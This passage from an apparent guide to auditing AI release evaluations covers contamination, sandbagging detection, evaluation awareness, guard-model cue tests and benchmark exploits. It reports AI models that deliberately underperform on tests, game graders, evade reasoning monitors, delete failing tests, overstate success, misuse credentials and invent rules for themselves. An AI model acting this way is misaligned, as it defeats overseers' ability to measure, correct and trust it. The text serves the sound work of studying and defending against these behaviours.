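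Inside knowledge of a test helps a model most when the test is unfair. If hidden tests enforce requirements that the prompt leaves out, a capable model without inside knowledge fails the task, while a contaminated one passes. An OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, partly for this reason. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it called increasingly contaminated, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

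The outputs do not show how K3.1 Pro learned the hidden rules. Moonshot may have trained it on the test files, or the model may have learned the rules from web pages or from another model's answers. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which announced the model, came out before the R40 report and so does not respond to it. If Moonshot has replied since, the reply is not easy to find.

An auditor can set up a cleaner version of this check in advance by adding a few arbitrary requirements to the grader that no model could guess, such as a particular reference number in the reply. The auditor leaves these requirements out of the task instructions and does not count them towards the score. A model that meets them has had access to the grader or to something derived from it.

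### Test items in a base model's memory

A base model is a language model that its developer has not yet trained to follow instructions, so it continues whatever text it receives. Qin and colleagues used this behavior to look for test items in four public base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a test, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out the next questions in the same test.

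The researchers counted an item as leaked only if a model produced all of it, including the question, any answer options and the correct answer, without the item being in the prompt. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, leaked 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including the reference solutions. It also leaked 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. One of the leaked programming problems included the original's misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA.

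WinoGrande gives a useful estimate of the false alarm rate. The test consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. Each of the four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of the test.

The researchers then recalculated every score, marking the leaked items wrong and keeping the total number of items unchanged. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

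| Base model | Original average over 20 tests | Leaked items marked wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | −1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | −1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | −5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | −16.6 |

Counting leaked items as wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. The new score is only a lower bound on ability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked items without the leak. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7% because only 3.7% of the items did not leak, and it got all of those right.

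The published figures allow a fairer comparison, between ERNIE's accuracy on the leaked items and its accuracy on the rest. On GSM8K, it scored 91.2% originally and 17.2% after the correction, with 80.1% of the items leaked. It therefore solved about 92% of the leaked items and between 86% and 87% of the others. On OpenBookQA, the figures are about 99% and 97%. The leak may have added only a few points to these scores, or the model may also have seen the other items without reciting them, since the check detects only text that the model writes out. Testing the model on new items could show which explanation is correct.

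At a behaviour gate, an auditor can mark every leaked item wrong to get a floor for the model's score. If the model still passes, contamination of those items cannot explain the pass. The new model in the invented suite has a margin of four, so five leaked items among those it passed would be enough to put its result in doubt. At a capability gate, the same correction would lower the score and make release easier, so an auditor should not use it there.

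The four findings of autumn 2026 have had different amounts of checking:

| Finding | First report | Rerun by Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tasks lower agents' scores | Lo and Lo, many agents | Confirmed for two models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro states hidden rules | Schaeffer and Räuker, 23.3% of attempts against none for K3 | Confirmed in direction, 14.3% of tasks against 1.6% |
| It follows a hidden rule that the task contradicts | Schaeffer and Räuker | None reported |
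| Base models write out test items | Qin and colleagues | Their own finding |

### Paired edits with a placebo

An altered scenario may differ from the original in several ways, and a model's answers can change even when nothing important has. Medical trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. Demirkiran and Ernstberger applied the same idea to guards, which are models that check each action an AI agent proposes and block the unsafe ones.

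They ask, in order, whether a simple cue predicts which steps the dataset labels unsafe, whether the guard's decisions correlate with that cue, and whether changing only the cue changes the guard's decision. Positive answers to the first two don't show that the guard relies on the cue, because it may be correctly responding to real danger that accompanies the cue. In their data, for instance, an INFORMATION tag surrounds text that an attacker has planted. The tag appears in all 352 unsafe steps, but also in 321 of the 868 safe ones.

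For the third question, they chose 64 steps containing the tag, half of them safe, before running any guard on the edited versions. Each step had five versions:

- the original
- one with the tag renamed to say that the content was untrusted and external
- one with the tools given meaningless names
- one with both changes
- a placebo that changed only the spacing between parts of the record

They showed every version to Claude Haiku 4.5 three times, mixing the order so that any drift in the service would affect all versions alike.

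If g(x) is 1 when the guard blocks step x, and T(x) is the edited step, the effect of an edit is the average change in the chance of blocking:

Δ_T = (1/n) Σ [P(g(T(x)) = 1) − P(g(x) = 1)].

The auditor subtracts the same quantity for the placebo. Without this subtraction, a guard that reacts to any change in formatting would seem to depend on the cue.

Renaming the tag reduced Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 points, and disguising the tools raised it by 11.5. Both effects remained after subtracting the placebo's effect. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so only its false alarms on the safe half changed, falling by about 17 points with the renamed tag and rising by about 23 with the disguised tools. A developer could have made this guard look considerably more accurate by renaming a tag.

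The effect was specific to one model, Haiku. The same edits changed the blocking rate of GPT-5.6 Luna by 0 and 1 points, and renaming the tag changed only 3 of 64 decisions by the guard TS-Guard. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had picked Haiku because, among seven configurations, its decisions on safe steps were the most closely associated with the tag, so a large effect was more likely there than in the others. They also had no independent check that the edits preserved the meaning. The new tag marks the content as untrusted more clearly, and a guard could reasonably take that into account, although one would expect a clearer warning to increase blocking.

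An auditor of the invented gate could make three separate edits to each scenario. The placebo edit changes something trivial, such as the supplier's name. The cue edit changes something that often accompanies the forbidden action but does not make it forbidden, such as the word "invoice". The requirement edit changes whether the user has authorised the action, so the right answer changes too. A model that understands authority should change its answer only after the requirement edit. A model fitted to the gate may change its answer after the cue edit but not after the requirement edit. Two people who don't know the purpose of the edits should first confirm which ones change the right answer.

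### How repeated use wears out a sealed set

When an auditor runs sealed items on a model through its developer's own service, the developer receives the text of every item. To treat the set as still sealed, the auditor has to trust the developer not to keep or use that text.

A sealed set also loses value when people learn only the scores. Suppose a developer makes ten small changes to a model, one after another. Each change alters about 2% of the marks on a 400-item sealed set at random and has no effect on the true pass rate of 91%. If the developer keeps every change that raises the sealed score and undoes the rest, by a rough calculation the score will end up about two points too high. The developer hasn't cheated and nobody has read an item, but because the sealed scores were used to choose changes, the set no longer measures how the model does on unseen items.

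In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy for machine learning competitions, where entrants test many submissions on the same hidden data. Their method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of two points, each of the ten meaningless changes would have about a 0.2% chance of raising the reported score, so the developer would usually learn nothing from them.

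Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general method the same year, the reusable holdout. The developer has an open development set, and a program holds a sealed set. When the developer asks for a candidate's score, the program compares the candidate's scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing about the sealed items. If they differ by more than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, the developer has probably overfitted, and the program returns the sealed score, also with noise added. Each time the program returns a sealed score, it uses up part of a fixed budget, and the sealed set has to be retired when the budget runs out.

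Both methods suit research better than they suit a release gate with a narrow margin. A program that treats scores within three points as equal cannot distinguish 94% from 96%. The Ladder keeps the best announced score reasonably accurate, but a "pass" or "fail" alone is enough for the developer to select a candidate that passed by luck. An auditor therefore also has to limit the number of attempts and use the remaining sealed items only for the final model.

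### Choosing and refreshing the test

A developer that knows what kinds of task a test covers can exploit the test without learning any of its items. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator publishes its scoring rule and how it will choose tasks, then the developer chooses a model and receives the score as its reward. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best model for society if it omits some important tasks, because the developer has no reason to work on the omitted ones.

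The evaluator does better by drawing tasks at random from a private collection. A developer that can't tell which tasks will come up does best by preparing for everything it thinks might, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. If μ is the real importance of each task and π is the developer's belief about how likely it is to come up, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most

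4B × TV(μ, π).

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Since the loss can never exceed B, the formula is useful only when TV is below a quarter. The guarantee therefore requires the developer's beliefs to be fairly accurate.

The developer learns more about what the evaluator has with each round of testing. After m of N possible tasks have been revealed, the bound becomes 4B × m/(m + N), assuming that the developer's beliefs matched real importance at the start. The bound reaches B, and stops guaranteeing anything, once m is a third of N. With 1,200 possible tasks and 40 revealed per round, that takes ten rounds. This is an upper limit, so the actual damage may be smaller.

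Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier. Suppose the auditor of the invented gate has a bank of 2,000 sealed scenarios and retires each one after use. If the auditor draws 400 per release, the bank lasts five releases, and the standard error is about 1.0 point for a model that passes 95% of the bank. Drawing 100 makes the bank last twenty releases but raises the standard error to 2.1 points, which is too large when a model can pass the gate by a single point.

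Replacing old items with new ones of the same kinds doesn't solve the problem, because the developer has been learning which kinds to expect. Truong and colleagues argue that the evaluator has to keep adding tasks that cover gaps found through outside feedback. For the invented gate, if a model in ordinary use changed a colleague's calendar without permission, the evaluator should add a new family of scenarios about calendars rather than more scenarios about invoices.

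Their game fits a leaderboard better than a release gate, where a developer gains nothing from points above the pass mark and may be able to try again. A developer that needs only 95% can also neglect any one kind of task that makes up less than 5% of the draw and still pass. The auditor should therefore set a minimum score for each kind of scenario as well as for the whole set.

Keeping a test secret also hides its faults. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could read them, and a sealed set may contain just as many. Publishing each batch of scenarios after it is retired lets outsiders find bad items and challenge the results that depended on them, but it also shows developers what the next batch may look like.

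## Checking whether a model behaves differently when tested

New test items can expose a model that someone fitted to a test, but only if the model behaves on them as it would in real work. Suppose that a model can solve 58% of a set of cyberattack tasks but solves only 42% when it detects that it is being tested. It will score about 42% on both the original tasks and new ones, so comparing the two scores will show nothing unusual. Its pattern of answers may also look normal on a person-fit test.

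Checking whether a model behaves differently when tested matters most at a capability gate, which a model passes with a low score. A model can't score far above its ability without help, but it can score below it on any test.

A model can sandbag without scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could train a model to fool evaluators, or could cause sandbagging by accident in a superficial attempt to remove a dangerous skill.

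At least one released model has deliberately underperformed on a test without being trained to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI describes a test in which the model is told that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment. OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of its training. Because o3 dates from 2025 and the test states the incentive outright, the rate is weak evidence of how newer models behave in real release evaluations. But evaluations that block release above a capability threshold create the same incentive, and developers publish their release rules.

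### A blinded search for underperforming models

Taylor, Black and their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could find sandbagging in practice. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that underperformed on at least one test and three that were honest. A hidden trigger restored the full ability of the two underperformers, so the organisers could confirm that they were holding back.

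A blue team of similar size then had to identify the underperformers without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models. It could compare each suspect with one weak model that it knew to be honest, but not with the other suspects, because a real auditor usually has only one suspect. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each underperformer was underperforming and at most 50% suspicious of each honest model, and a referee had to find its evidence clear.

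| Model | Truth | Suspicion without training access | Suspicion with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, and it was willing to deploy only Cedar, one of the two underperformers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. The team's percentages probably exaggerate its confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme answers.

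Checks based on the models' outputs failed to flag Cedar, which was sandbagging, and cast suspicion on honest models. The most worrying case was Yew, a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team was 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging. The team had expected the suspects to be more capable than the comparison model, so ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Prompting was no more reliable, because some honest models improved as much as the underperformers did, even in response to irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses.

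Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better. They flagged Cedar on many tests, but they also flagged honest models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

The red team was trying hard to win. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two underperforming models, had moderate suspicions about the other and didn't accuse any honest models. Taylor and colleagues think that current models probably couldn't reliably sandbag undetected unless someone trained them to. The result is therefore most relevant to an auditor who can't rule out a dishonest developer.

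### Training on one correct answer

The most effective check was to train the suspect model on a single correct answer. The blue team chose a task that the model struggled with, trained a copy of the model repeatedly on a stronger model's solution, and then reran the whole test on the copy. One example can teach very little, so a large gain suggests that the model already had the ability.

Cedar's scores rose sharply, and they rose most on the tests where it had been holding back most. The method would also have worked on Oak. After the game, the researchers found that one correct answer raised Oak's score by about 35 points on the computer security tasks where it underperformed. During the game, the blue team had no time to train Oak on those tasks. It used examples from two other tests instead, saw no improvement on the security tasks and became less suspicious. The examples therefore have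 to come from the test being checked, since a model may hold back only on that test.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, and the honest comparison model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Nearly every model became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves.

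METR's guidelines on eliciting a model's abilities list many reasons why a model may unintentionally do badly on a test, such as using the wrong format, giving up early or waiting for a confirmation that never comes. A single example can fix faults like these in a model that isn't deliberately underperforming.

The gain from training can also overstate how much ability was hidden. Training raised Oak's score on the security tasks by 35 points, but its hidden trigger raised the score by only 13, so most of the gain from training was not ability that the red team had hidden.

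This is why the method is better at removing underperformance than at proving it. The auditor can remove it by bringing out the model's ability and using the new score, but proving it also requires showing that an honest model would have gained less. A capability gate only requires removing underperformance, since a model that can carry out cyberattacks after a little training is dangerous whether or not it was hiding the skill.

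The evidence for the method is promising but thin. It comes from ten models in total and one blue team, and both underperformers in the main game came from the same base model. Models built to underperform may be easier to restore than models that develop the behavior on their own. A model could also perform well during the training and underperform again elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct answer to train on.

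### A procedure for a capability gate

An auditor can turn this check into a procedure:

1. Before any run, write down the pass mark, the training settings and the rules for interpreting the results.
2. Divide the tasks into a development set and a test set.
3. For each kind of task, prepare one correct demonstration from the development set.
4. Choose several comparison models that the auditor has good reason to think are honest, with abilities close to the suspect's.
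5. Train copies of the suspect and the comparison models in the same way, and use the development set to decide when to stop.
6. Run every original and every trained copy on the test set.
7. Use the suspect's highest score for the release decision, and its gain relative to the comparison models to judge whether it was holding back.

The fifth step corrects a weakness in the game, where the blue team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test itself. A gain selected this way reflects luck as well as ability, as does the top score when a developer chooses the best of many candidates. Several comparison models are needed because honest models differ in how much they gain.

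It also helps to include a model deliberately trained to underperform, as METR suggests, to check that the procedure can detect one. METR also advises researchers not to use their discretion over which runs to drop or repeat in a way that lowers the total score. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the invented suite gains a capability gate with a test set of 400 cyberattack tasks. The developer may release the model without extra safeguards only if the model solves at most 50% of them. For simplicity, the table shows one comparison model.

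| Invented scores | As submitted | After training on one example | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 42 | 58 | +16 |
| Honest comparison model | 40 | 47 | +7 |

The new model gained 9 points more than the comparison model. If the four scores come from independent samples, the standard error of that difference is

√([0.42 × 0.58 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.47 × 0.53] / 400) ≈ 4.9 points,

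so z is 1.8 and the p-value is about 0.07. The auditor can't conclude that the model was sandbagging. But the score of 58% has a 95% interval of about 53% to 63%, all of it above the pass mark. The model fails the gate even though the auditor has proved nothing about why its first score was low.

An outside auditor can follow this procedure only if the developer allows training on a copy of the model. The procedure also doesn't work for a behaviour gate. Training the copy on an example of asking before paying an invoice would teach it to pass, so the result wouldn't show how the submitted model behaves in real use. At a behaviour gate, the auditor has to find out whether the model recognises the test and whether recognising it changes what the model does.

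### How often models recognise a test

Models appear to be getting better at recognising tests. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* stated that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Newer models may therefore easily recognise as artificial a test environment that looked realistic to earlier ones.

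Chinese models have also become better at recognising safety tests, according to findings that Neo Research, a safety testing lab in Singapore, published in June 2026. It ran models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu through a version of Anthropic's tests in which fictional events threaten a model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the rate at which these models recognised the tests had risen within a few months from almost zero to near that of American models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 39% for GLM 5.1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%. The Next Web takes the metric to mean that a model both recognised the test and adjusted its answers, but Chow's article describes only recognition, and the rates alone don't show how much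 behaviour changed.

A developer can produce a model that thinks about tests without training it on any safety test. During the capability-only part of o3's training, the share of alignment test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though its training included no alignment tests. Reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", is probably useful for scoring well on many kinds of task, so ordinary training may reward it.

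Later safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. In another test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the second result meant that the model had become more honest, or that it still thought about the grader but had stopped writing this down.

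An auditor who counts mentions of tests in a model's written reasoning therefore gets only a minimum for how often the model recognises a test. The count may also become less useful with newer models. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Anthropic also checks the model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test influenced the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the level at which awareness is linked to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects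 that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the safety scores for the effect.

Ivanov quotes an earlier system card in which Anthropic researchers suppressed one internal signal that distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, and the model mentioned tests less often. Suppressing other signals, including random ones, had much smaller effects. This is good evidence that recognising tests had improved the model's score. A developer could run the same check on any behavioural test that decides release, and report the results with and without the signal suppressed.

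### What the model thinks the test is for

A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

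The models often misunderstood the purpose of the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A model on guard against planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it comes across while working.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it.

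This gives a developer another way to change a gate result. Adding a sentence to the instructions that hints at the test's purpose could turn a failure into a pass without any change to the items or the grader. For the invented gate on unauthorised actions, the auditor should run the new model with no mention of a test, with a neutral statement that this is a test, and with the test's objective named. If the model scores 96% only when the objective is named, it hasn't passed the gate.

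The neutral statement may matter more for other models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to use a forbidden shortcut and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still exploited a flawed grader in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the difference between two versions of the same model is a reason to repeat the check on every new model.

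### Comparison with real use

The most direct check is to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in similar real situations. The excess-gain calculation works here too, with real situations in place of fresh items.

Finding similar test and real-use situations to compare is hard. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that their matching is approximate, so some of the gap they measured may come from differences in difficulty. According to Infobae's figures, the models they studied remarked on being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Because the models sometimes made these remarks during real use too, an auditor should look at the difference between the two rates rather than the test rate alone.

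OpenAI found that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. Ranking isn't enough when release depends on a fixed pass mark, since a model's rate in real use may be well above or below its test score.

Studying real use also takes a lot of data. If one session in 200 involves a decision about permission, the auditor of the invented gate needs about 80,000 sessions per model to find 400 such decisions. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions at least once, the auditor needs about 30,000 sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and overstating success in about 2%. In one case, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after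 deleting one that it couldn't get to work. A sample of that size can measure faults this common, but it may miss much rarer ones.

The public can't use a model before its release, so evidence from public use comes too late to inform that decision. The developer's own staff can provide some evidence by using the model earlier, but their work differs from that of most customers. Monitors also miss some misbehaviour, and when a safeguard stops an action, no one sees what the model would have done next.

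A developer can test a new model by replaying old conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has the new model continue from the same point as the old one. For agents, a second model simulates the tool responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. The developer can then compare the old and new models in the same situations. But mistakes in the simulated responses can reveal that the situation is artificial, and the model may then behave differently, which is what the replay was supposed to prevent. The auditor should therefore compare how often the model suspects a test in replays and in live sessions.

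Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations. OpenAI has tried a public substitute, in which five of its models wrote new replies to about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. It compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with its best estimates of the rates in real use. Any outside group could generate the replies and measure the rates in them, but only the developer has the figures from real use. People also use AI differently now than when the WildChat conversations took place, so those conversations may not bring out current faults.

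Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the agents keep changing a task until the model misbehaves, their findings don't show how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. A developer could reasonably block a release because of these findings, but couldn't use them to show that a model meets a 95% standard.

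## What independent audits need and where they fail

Most of the checks described so far need something only the developer can provide. Anyone can recompute an average from published percentages, but re-grading requires the saved answers, and training a model on one correct answer requires a copy of the model. Readers of an audit should therefore find out what the auditor had access to before weighing the conclusions.

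### Which check needs which access

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Recompute the aggregate; test each component's change for significance | Which items changed, and whether the description fits the actual run |
| Item-level results, linked across models | Run McNemar's test and person-fit; compare groups of items; find deletions | Whether the marks are right |
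| Saved responses | Have people re-mark disputed answers; take a fingerprint of the model | How another version of the grader would mark them |
| Grader and harness versions | Cross-score both models; compare the run with the plan on the freeze list | Whether someone fitted the model to the items |
| Earlier model versions | Rerun agent tasks; calculate the excess gain on fresh items | Why the new model improved |
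| Training records | Look for lookalike scenarios; count the candidates | How much that training changed the model's behaviour |
| Permission to fine-tune | Bring out ability that a model may be hiding | Whether the model was holding back |

An accurate score can be published with a wrong description. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card had described a grading change to BenchCAD, one of its multimodal tests, but Anthropic had run the published scores before making that change. This looks like an ordinary mistake, and BenchCAD doesn't decide a release. But a reviewer would have needed more than the published score to find it. With a record of the grader version used for each run, they could have found it in minutes.

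An auditor also has to know which version of the model was tested. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and its trials of chemical and biological assistance on an earlier version of Mythos 5 that had no refusal training. This is good practice when a release decision depends on capability, because refusals would hide what the model can do. But Anthropic did not directly compare that version's performance with the final model's, and only expects the two to be broadly similar. Outside evaluators may also receive a version with refusal training, one without it, or both.

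### What a public interface can show

An outsider who can only send requests to the public service can still write fresh scenarios, alter familiar ones, vary what they tell the model about the purpose of the test, and save a fingerprint to compare with later answers. If the developer still serves the old model, the outsider can also calculate an excess gain. These checks can show how the service behaves on the outsider's own items.

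Outside auditors can't establish from their own test scenarios how the model scored on a private release evaluation, which items the developer dropped, or how many candidates the developer tried. If a model passes the release evaluation but does badly on the auditors' scenarios, they have good grounds to ask for records, though the two tests may simply differ in difficulty.

Capability gates are especially hard to check this way, because safeguards limit the public's access to the model. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security. An outsider's cyberattack score for Fable is therefore partly a score for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, so a public tester could see a higher score from the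 newer version even if the underlying ability had not changed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. This helps some testers, but it lets the developer decide who may test.

### Inability or blocking

In June 2026 Anthropic briefly used a safeguard that made this problem much worse. The original system card for Fable 5 described limits on requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Unlike the limits on cybersecurity and biology, these would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would answer less effectively instead of handing the request to another model. The blogger Willison (2026) copied out this passage before Anthropic replaced it.

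Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed but hid when it was operating. A careful tester could know that some results were unreliable but not which ones. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash began within hours of the release. The critics she quotes objected mostly to losing access without notice and to a leading company holding back its rivals. A tester had a narrower complaint, that a weak answer could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that Anthropic had suppressed it.

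Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a test of AI research ability might consist almost entirely of requests they affect.

Anthropic apologised and changed course within two days of the launch. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. That is a real advantage against people trying to get round the limits, but an invisible safeguard also undermines every outside measurement in the area it covers. Anthropic now calls the choice "the wrong tradeoff".

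Flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason and a category. To see what difference this makes to a tester, suppose a model solves 192 of 400 AI research tasks, or 48%, in another invented test with a 50% limit for release.

A tester who knows that the service blocked 80 of the 400 tasks can calculate that the model solved 192 of the 320 it attempted, or 60%. Without the safeguard, its score on all 400 tasks would be between 48%, if it failed every blocked task, and 68%, if it solved them all. The tester can see that the result is inconclusive and ask for access without the safeguard. A tester who didn't know about the blocking would have reported 48%, which is a pass.

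In November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report. Edwin Arbus, who handles communications for Anthropic, denied the accusation but acknowledged that the company had limited the AI research ability of Fable 5.2. He distinguished this from secretly spoiling a user's work.

In Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Arbus blamed much of the trouble on excessive caution. He said that during a long task, Claude may make up rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. His best evidence is that Opus 5.5, which did not have the training change, does the same. An auditor could make this comparison for other faults too, because a fault that also appears in a model without the change probably has another cause.

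Asking the model about its behaviour can't replace an independent audit. Drew Breunig, a startup founder quoted by Soha, points out that a chatbot nearly always apologises when a user accuses it of something, even if it made the right choice. Refusal messages show only that something was blocked. They don't help a tester decide whether a weak answer came from a limit Anthropic trained into the model, a rule the model invented, or an ordinary mistake.

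### Auditing the test itself

A model can score well on a faulty test without having the skill being tested, and an auditor with the test's code can look for such faults before any model takes the test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a program that does this by using a coding agent to search a benchmark for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks.

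Researchers ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, covering programming, web browsing, and desktop and command-line work. It found a working exploit for each one. On nine of them, the exploit scored close to 100% without solving any tasks, using only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. BenchJack recorded 219 separate flaws in total.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks without fatal design faults. Two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds. These results cover only attacks that BenchJack could find, so a stronger attacker might find others.

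An exploitable test doesn't prove that any particular model exploited it. An auditor needs the model's transcripts to show that. Wang and colleagues cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, which claimed 81.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' history.

Wang and colleagues also turned their findings into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, which includes attacking the test before releasing it. The simplest such attack is to run a model that does nothing. It should score zero on a programming test, but it would score 100% on the invented gate unless the auditor also included tasks that the user has authorised.

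OpenAI's 2026 audits of two related benchmarks mostly found the opposite fault, tests that reject correct solutions. In February, OpenAI announced that it had examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found this fault in at least 59.4% of the 138. Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe this audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass. The difference matters at a capability gate, where rejecting correct solutions makes a model look weaker and so favours release.

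OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 or so faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI left out. This selection also makes it hard to find tests that accept bad work, since those turn up among the passes. BenchJack found such a weakness in SWE-bench Verified. An auditor of a release test should therefore sample both passes and failures.

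OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro was reassuring in one respect, because the company was criticising a benchmark it had recommended. But OpenAI's own models compete on both tests, so its findings should be checked by someone without a competing product.

### When the audit is wrong

An audit is also software, and a broken one can produce plausible numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe their audit of five safety benchmarks on two small open-weight models. They edited each question in ways that should change the answer and in ways that should not, much like the requirement and placebo edits for the invented gate. They found five kinds of failure in their own audit that a reader could not have seen in the results.

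| Failure | What happened in their audit |
|---|---|
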